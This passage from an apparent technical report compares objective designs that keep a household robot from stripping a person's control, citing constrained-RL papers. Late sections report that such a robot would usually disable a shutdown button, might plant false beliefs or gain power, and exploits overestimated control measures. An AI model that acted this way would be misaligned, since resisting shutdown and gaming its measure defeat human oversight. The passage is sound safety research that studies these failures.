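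Every five minutes, the controller tried to minimize energy use by choosing 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It had to respect 59 limits on the settings and 24 on sensor readings. It could always check the limits on settings in advance, but it had to predict the sensor readings.

The controller made its predictions with an ensemble of 10 neural networks, which differed in their random starting weights and the order in which they received the data. It generated up to 100,000 candidate combinations of settings and discarded any for which the ensemble's average prediction plus one standard deviation broke any of the 24 limits. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty, but 5 percent of the time it tried a less certain one in order to learn.

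A k of 1 is small for a search of that size. If the errors were normal and independent, about 16,000 of every 100,000 candidates just over a limit would pass. But the candidates' errors were probably closely related, and the building managers accepted a small amount of violation.

Each trial lasted three months, and the new controller alternated daily with Trane's rule-based one. The new controller saved about 9 percent of energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. It met its limits most of the time, about as often as the older controller did. The trials were too short to compare the system with and without particular features, so they do not show how much the margin contributed.

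The sensors' readings drifted over the months and jumped when technicians recalibrated them. In one case, the limit on the water temperature was 45°F, and the sensor inside a chiller read 2 degrees higher than the main sensor used to check the limit. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would read 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a success because the controller had corrected for a miscalibrated sensor. It also shows an optimizer in a real building going right up to its limit. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been 2 degrees too warm, and the ensemble could not have detected the error because all 10 networks learned from the same readings.

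Some of the limits were too tight. At times they conflicted and ruled out every action the new controller could consider, so it returned control of the plant to the rule-based controller. The engineers also found that the rule-based controller sometimes took actions that the new one would have taken if its limits had allowed them. They worked with Trane to relax those limits. This was probably reasonable, because the building managers had never before had to write down their requirements so precisely, and even the rule-based controller broke some of the limits as first written.

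Reinforcement learning now has many other uses outside the laboratory. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) devotes a chapter to them, covering recommendations, pricing, inventory and physical systems, but still describes the algorithms as brittle and dependent on accurate simulators. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator for their buildings, and developers are unlikely to have one for a person at home.

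### What a margin cannot do

A large margin can leave the robot with no permitted plan. Suppose the person breaks a leg, and no plan can leave them with more than 4 bits of control. Several plans would still keep them well above the floor, but a robot with a margin of 1.32 bits accepts only plans with an estimate of at least 4.32, so it rejects every plan. The cooling system could fall back on an older controller, but a household robot would need another fallback, such as using the plan with the highest estimated control until the person recovers.

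Margins are also tempting to cut, because they visibly lower the robot's score while the shortfalls they prevent go unseen. A margin of 0.93 bits lowers the score by 4.6 points every day. Halving it raises the score by 2.3 points at once, but also raises the chance that the person falls below the floor at least once during the year from 5 percent to about 96 percent. The operator may never find out, because the robot's estimates at the time of each decision will still be above 3 bits.

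Better measurement can leave the person with less control, because the robot doesn't have to allow for as much error. If engineers reduce the error from 0.3 bits to 0.1, the margin for a search of 10,000 plans shrinks from 1.32 bits to 0.44. The robot can then take away another 0.88 bits of control and still meet the same safety standard, and its score rises by 4.4 points.

A robot with a margin still treats control above its line as something to remove. With the larger margin, it reduces the person's control from 5 bits to an estimated 4.32, or from 32 outcomes to about 20. If the person later learns something new and gains another bit of control, the robot will remove that too when doing so improves the housework. Raising the line further would leave the person with more control, but the robot would leave them above the line only if its objective assigned value to that extra control.

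## Giving the AI a reason to stay above the floor

Someone might object that holding people at the floor is harmless if the floor is well chosen. If 3 bits of control is enough for a good life, the robot may as well trade any control above that for cleaner rooms and lower bills. If the person is badly off, whoever chose the floor set it too low.

But a designer sets a floor by deciding the least control anyone should have to live with, which is different from deciding how much people should normally have. Building codes set minimum ceiling heights, but hardly anybody wants every ceiling to be that low. Raising the floor to the level people would like wouldn't solve this, because it would forbid choices they want to make, such as leaving most matters to the robot during a week of flu.

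Philosophers have a similar dispute about sufficiency. Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. Paula Casal, in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), separates two claims that such views tend to combine. The positive claim is that it matters whether people reach the threshold, and the negative claim is that differences between people above it don't matter for fairness. Casal accepts the positive claim but rejects the negative one. A robot with only a floor goes further than the negative claim, because it gives no weight to control above 3 bits. Frankfurt's view doesn't support such a robot either, since by "enough" he means a level with which a person can reasonably be content, not a bare minimum.

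### A fixed bonus for each bit

The simplest way to reward the robot for leaving the person extra control is to keep the floor and add a fixed bonus for each bit the person has. As with the reward that replaced the floor in an earlier example, the threshold is 5 points a bit. With a smaller bonus, the person still ends up with 3 bits, and with a larger one they get all 6. No fixed bonus makes the robot settle at 4 or 5 bits.

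The change is more gradual if the six matters affect the score unequally, as in the earlier example where the robot lost 12 points over visitors, 8 over cooking, 4 over the timing of the chores and less over the rest. With a bonus of 5 points, the robot hands back the timing of the chores, which leaves the person with 4 bits and the robot with a task score of 90. With a bonus of 10, it also hands back the cooking. It hands back control over visitors only if the bonus exceeds 12, so the choices that disrupt the housework most come back last, however much the person values them.

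Suppose the task becomes ten times as valuable, perhaps because the person starts renting rooms to guests. The robot now loses 50 points for each bit it leaves the person. A bonus of 6 is now too small to affect what the robot does, so it leaves the person 3 bits instead of 6.

The robot also earns the bonus for control that exists only in its estimates. With a bonus of 6 points per bit, a real bit adds only 1 point to the total because it lowers the housework score by 5, while an imaginary bit adds all 6. A correctly measured plan that leaves the person 6 bits scores 106 points. The robot prefers a plan that leaves them 4 bits but whose control it overestimates by half a bit, because it scores that plan at 107.

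### A barrier near the floor

A logarithmic barrier makes each bit of control more valuable as the person gets closer to the floor. For example, the robot might maximize

100 − 5E + 2.5 × ln(E − 3)

The logarithm falls without limit as E approaches 3, so the robot never chooses a plan that it estimates at exactly 3 bits. Increasing E lowers the task score by 5 points per bit and raises the last term by 2.5 / (E − 3) per bit. These effects balance when E − 3 is 0.5, so the person has 3.5 bits and the task score is 82.5.

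The gap above the floor equals the barrier's weight divided by the points lost per bit of control. If each bit loses 1 point, the gap is 2.5 bits and the person has 5.5. If each bit loses 50 points, the gap is only 0.05 bits. With the earlier measurement error of 0.3 bits, the chance that the person is actually below the floor is then 43 percent, up from 4.8 percent with a gap of half a bit. A fixed margin of half a bit would not have shrunk. The designer could keep the gap at half a bit by raising the barrier's weight in proportion to the points lost per bit, but then the barrier would do the same job as a margin.

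Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a barrier of this kind for safe reinforcement learning in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*. They point out that the penalty in an ordinary Lagrangian method takes effect only after a violation. Their penalty starts inside the limit and equals −(1/τ) × ln(gap), where the designer chooses τ (tau). A pure logarithm becomes infinitely steep at the limit, which would destabilize training, so they replace it with a straight line of slope τ once the gap is smaller than 1/τ².

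Their formula for the implied Lagrange multiplier gives a gap of 1 / (τ × the price of control). With their usual τ of 20 and a price of 5 points per bit, the person in the household would have 3.01 bits. Lowering τ would widen the gap but also flatten the straight part, and if its slope is below 5, the robot gains by crossing the floor. The smallest τ that prevents this is therefore 5, which gives a gap of only 0.04 bits. These figures depend on the units of the score, so a designer would have to choose τ to suit those units.

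Yang and colleagues trained four simulated running robots and set each cost limit at half the cost an unconstrained agent incurred. The paper's preprint (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also gives results for trained agents under ten new random seeds.

| Task | Cost limit | Average cost in training | Average cost with new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 239 | 252.5 |
| Walker | 333 | 313 | 331.7 |
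| Ant | 465 | 449 | 465.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 432 | 443.4 |

During training, the agents stayed 3 to 6 percent inside their limits. With new seeds, the gap almost disappeared, and two averages exceeded the limit by less than their margins of error. Rewards on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah were 5 to 8 percent higher than in training. The preprint also reports that a larger τ raised both reward and cost, as the formula for the gap predicts.

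The barrier improved the consistency of the agent's costs more than their distance from the limit. On HalfCheetah, the barrier had an average cost of 432, with a confidence interval of ±16, compared with 515 ± 294 for the ordinary Lagrangian method. But a barrier doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay within the limit when it has to estimate its costs. An older logarithmic barrier method, IPO, exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks.

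Near the limit, the agent earns an extra reward for actions that strongly affect the cost, which encourages it to explore there. In the published formula, the reward depends on the size of the effect and not on its direction, so a household robot could earn it by trying actions that sharply reduce a person's control when that person has little to spare. The preprint describes activating the reward only when the change lowers the cost, and a household version would need that condition.

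Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, in *P2BPO*, had earlier designed a penalty that begins slightly inside the limit. They tested it on eight tasks with a limit of 25, and on six of them the average cost was between 22 and 27. It was 4.4 on a running task and 0 on another, but all eight competing methods also had a cost of 0 on the latter, so the limit probably didn't constrain the agent there. Dey and colleagues wanted to stop training from swinging back and forth across the limit, and they present the agent's keeping precisely to it as a merit. A gap of a few percent is enough to prevent the swings. To leave a person substantial control above the floor, a designer would have to make the penalty begin much further inside the limit.

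### A floor that the robot may break for a fee

A soft floor replaces the prohibition with a penalty for each bit below 3. Suppose the penalty is 8 points. The robot would gain 5 points by taking the person from 3 bits to 2 but lose 8, so it leaves the person at 3 bits, as it would under a hard floor.

Unlike a hard floor, a soft floor always gives the robot a best plan. If the person breaks a leg and no plan can leave them more than 2 bits of control, the robot leaves them 2 bits, because the penalty for taking away more would exceed the gain.

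The soft floor fails when the robot gains more from the task than it loses to the fee. If each bit of control the person keeps lowers the housework score by 50 points, the robot takes the remaining 3 bits, gaining 150 points for a fee of 24 and leaving the person with no control. With a barrier and a hard floor, higher stakes would have brought the person closer to 3 bits but not below it, apart from measurement errors. Lagrangian methods prevent a permanent violation by raising the fee for as long as the person is below the floor, but the person stays there until the fee is high enough to outweigh the gain.

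A robot that accounts for its own measurement errors can do worse still. If it aims slightly higher, it always loses 5 points per bit, but it saves the 8-point fee only when the person is really below the floor. The robot therefore gains by aiming higher only while the chance of a shortfall is above 5/8. With an error of 0.3 bits, it aims for about 2.9 bits, and the person is below the floor 62.5 percent of the time. To reduce that to 5 percent, the designer would have to raise the fee to 100 points a bit. If the task then became ten times as valuable, the chance of a shortfall would rise to 50 percent.

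Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, combine a soft limit with a bonus for staying inside it. Their algorithm is called IP3O. Beyond the limit, the penalty is η times the violation. Inside the limit, the penalty turns into a bonus that grows with the gap and then levels off. For a person g bits above the floor, the bonus would be

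η × α × (1 − e^(−g/α))

where α (alpha) sets how quickly the bonus levels off.

Hazra and colleagues considered a bonus that grows at a constant rate but rejected it because it could outweigh the task reward. Their example is a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path runs close to the water, where the robot might fall in. If the bonus for safety is too large, the robot stays so far from the water that it never reaches the rock.

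With η = 10 and α = 0.5, control just above the household's 3-bit floor earns the robot 10 points per bit. The rate falls to 5 points per bit at 0.35 bits above the floor, so the person has 3.35 bits of control. But the floor is soft, so the robot takes all of the person's control if the housework becomes ten times as valuable.

Hazra and colleagues state in a theorem that their method reaches a solution of the original constrained problem if η is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. The household example contradicts this. The multiplier is 5 and η is 10, so the condition holds, but the solution of the constrained problem is at 3 bits and IP3O's objective is highest at 3.35. The proof assumes that the bonus is never larger than the multiplier times the gap, which is false close to the limit when η exceeds the multiplier. At a gap of 0.1 bits, for example, the bonus is about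 0.9 points and the multiplier times the gap is 0.5. The theorem's error is good for a person's control, because a method that reached exactly the same solution would leave no gap. Elsewhere, Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus may reduce the reward, and they give an upper bound on the loss.

In Hazra and colleagues' experiments on two running tasks with a cost limit of 25, agents with α = 0.1 earned more reward but often exceeded the limit. Agents with α = 0.5 kept to the limit best while earning reasonable rewards, and higher values brought no clear improvement. In navigation tasks, for which the researchers chose α = 0.1, agents again often violated the limit. In a third set of tasks, with α = 1, the agents had the best safety record of the methods tested, apart from slight violations in one task, and earned slightly less reward.

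### An allowance for lost task score

A task allowance is the amount of housework the robot may give up to leave the person more control. The robot first finds the highest score among the plans that don't go below the floor. Here that score is 85. With an allowance of 5 points, the robot then considers every permitted plan that scores at least 80 and picks the one that leaves the person the most control. That plan scores 80 and leaves them 4 bits.

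Even an allowance of zero would settle ties in the person's favour, so if the person's control didn't lower the task score, the robot would leave all six matters to them. The floor is still needed, because without it the best score is 100, and an allowance of 5 points would give the person only 1 bit.

This kind of planning is called lexicographic because it ranks objectives as a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by the second. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib developed it for Markov decision processes in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2015). They call the allowance "slack", though this report uses that word for the gap above the floor. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein applied the idea to unwanted side effects in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020). Their agent puts its assigned task first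 and reduces side effects as far as the allowance permits. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues extended lexicographic methods to agents that learn by trial and error in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

In a plan with many steps, the robot can't use its whole allowance of 5 points at every step. If points count 1 percent less with each later step, a loss of 5 points at every step adds up to 500. To keep the total within 5 points, the robot can lose at most 0.05 points per step.

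A robot with an allowance also ends up at a limit, but the limit is on the task score. If it overestimates a plan's score by 2 points, it accepts a plan that actually scores 78, and the person has 4.4 bits of control. If it underestimates by 2 points, the person has 3.6 bits. Both amounts are above the floor, and such errors lower the score or reduce the person's spare control before they threaten the minimum.

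Errors in measuring control still matter because the robot picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is likely to be an overestimate (the optimizer's curse). They can also distort the first step, finding the best permitted score. For example, the robot might choose among the earlier 100 plans, which each leave the person 2.5 bits and score 87.5, and two new plans that leave 3.5 and 4 bits. At least one of the 100 almost always passes the floor test by mistake. The best permitted score then appears to be 87.5, so the robot accepts only plans that score 82.5 or more, which rules out the 4-bit plan. It usually chooses the 3.5-bit plan, but about 22 percent of the time it chooses a forbidden plan with a higher estimate. With a floor and no allowance, it would choose a forbidden plan 99 percent of the time.

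A fixed allowance loses its effect as stakes rise. If each extra bit of control lowers the score by 50 points, an allowance of 5 points gives the person only a tenth of a bit. The designer can avoid this by setting the allowance as a share of the difference in score between the best permitted plan and the plan with full control. Those plans score 85 and 70, so an allowance of 5 points is a third of the difference. If the task becomes ten times as valuable, the difference is 150 points and a third of it is 50, so the person still has 4 bits. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change this allowance, but it would change one set as a percentage of the best score.

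### Human power as the only objective

At the far end of the range, the robot has no task score and no floor. Heitzig and Potham propose an objective that combines the control of everyone affected. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the individual levels in bits, the group's power at a given moment is

−log₂ ( 2^(−ξE₁) + 2^(−ξE₂) + … )

The parameter ξ (xi), which is greater than 0, sets how much extra weight the formula gives to the people with the least control. Suppose two people live in the house, one with 1 bit of power and one with 5, and ξ is 1. An extra bit for the first person raises the group's power by 0.92 bits, while an extra bit for the second raises it by only 0.04.

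This weighting protects people strongly but does not set a floor. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to k others who start at 1 bit can make up for it if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, which is three people when ξ = 2. But in a town of 1,000 people with 1 bit each, the same formula would let the AI take one person's only bit if everyone else gained a little over 0.002 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect some readers to find even this aversion to inequality extreme, and they defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

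The robot also maximizes the long-term version of this figure softly. The probability that it chooses an action is proportional to 2 raised to the power β times the action's long-term value in bits. Suppose the household robot has seven plans, which leave the person 0 to 6 whole bits of control, and each plan's long-term value equals that number of bits. With β = 1, the robot leaves the person 5 or 6 bits about three quarters of the time and fewer than 3 bits 5.5 percent of the time. With β = 3, the chance of fewer than 3 bits drops to about 0.02 percent. A higher β prevents more of these accidental losses but makes the robot more likely to exploit faults in the measure.

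According to Heitzig and Potham, such a robot would still be useful, because a person can attain more goals when it follows their instructions. It would also make binding commitments about its own behaviour, since people can plan better if they know how it will react.

### Which problems come back

Rewarding a robot more for a person's control gives it more reason to keep options open that the person wants to close. If someone asks the robot to take over the heating for good, a robot with only a floor agrees as long as 3 bits remain. A robot with a bonus of 6 points per bit scores higher by leaving the choice with the person. A robot with a task allowance also leaves the choice with the person if the lost points fit within the allowance. The copilot that hovered when its bonus was too large had the same problem.

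Heitzig and Potham's robot delays carrying out irreversible orders for a related reason. The person can still change their mind until it acts. It eventually obeys, since otherwise the person could not attain the goal. In one of their examples, the person makes mistakes 10 percent of the time and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1 percent. In that case, the robot asks for one confirmation before acting. That seems reasonable for a major decision like selling a car, but tiresome for a minor one like closing a window.

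A second problem is that the robot may resist being switched off. Heitzig and Potham use a simple model to show that their robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because the person would permanently lose its help. It would leave a pause button working unless it expected the person to use either button too often, or unless the person depended on it too much. A more helpful robot would therefore be harder to switch off. Removing the reward for people's control would not solve this, because a robot that pursues only a task score may also resist being switched off, since it scores nothing afterwards.

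Heitzig and Potham also warn that the robot might give people false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would make everyone less able to reach their goals. They suggest that one possible remedy is to penalize the robot for differences between people's beliefs and its own model of human behaviour. The robot might also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such effects are undesirable, because the robot would cause them only when doing so increases human power as the formula measures it. That reasoning depends on the formula being right, and a robot that is rewarded more when people have more control also has more to gain from the formula's faults.

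Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner found that rewarding an AI for one person's control can also harm others in the same home. Heitzig and Potham's formula counts everybody, which reduces this problem but lets the AI trade one person's control for another's. A designer could give each resident a floor and add a modest reward for control above it.

Barriers and allowances limit all these incentives without removing them. With the logarithmic barrier, an extra bit is worth 5 points to the robot at 3.5 bits but about 0.8 points at 6 bits. With the allowance, the robot never gives up more than 5 points of housework, though it will give up all 5 to provide options nobody wants if the measure counts them.

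The table compares the designs when each bit lowers the housework score by 5 points and when it lowers it by 50. The percentages are for a single plan and an error of 0.3 bits.

| Design | Control at 5 points a bit | Control at 50 points a bit | What measurement error does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard floor alone | 3 bits | 3 bits | Puts the person below the floor half the time |
| Hard floor and a bonus of 6 points a bit | 6 bits | 3 bits | Makes plans with overestimated control look better |
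| Hard floor and a logarithmic barrier | 3.5 bits | 3.05 bits | Puts the person below the floor 4.8 percent of the time, or 43 percent at the higher stakes |
| Soft floor with a fee of 8 points a bit | 3 bits | 0 bits | Puts the person below the floor at least half the time |
| Soft floor and a bonus that levels off (η = 10, α = 0.5) | 3.35 bits | 0 bits | Puts the person below the floor 12 percent of the time at the lower stakes |
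| Hard floor and an allowance of 5 points | 4 bits | 3.1 bits | Costs points first, but forbidden plans can still get through a wide search |
| Hard floor and an allowance of a third of the difference | 4 bits | 4 bits | The same as for the fixed allowance at the lower stakes |
| Human power alone, softly maximized (β = 1) | Usually 5 or 6 bits | The same, because there is no task score | Makes plans with overestimated control more likely |
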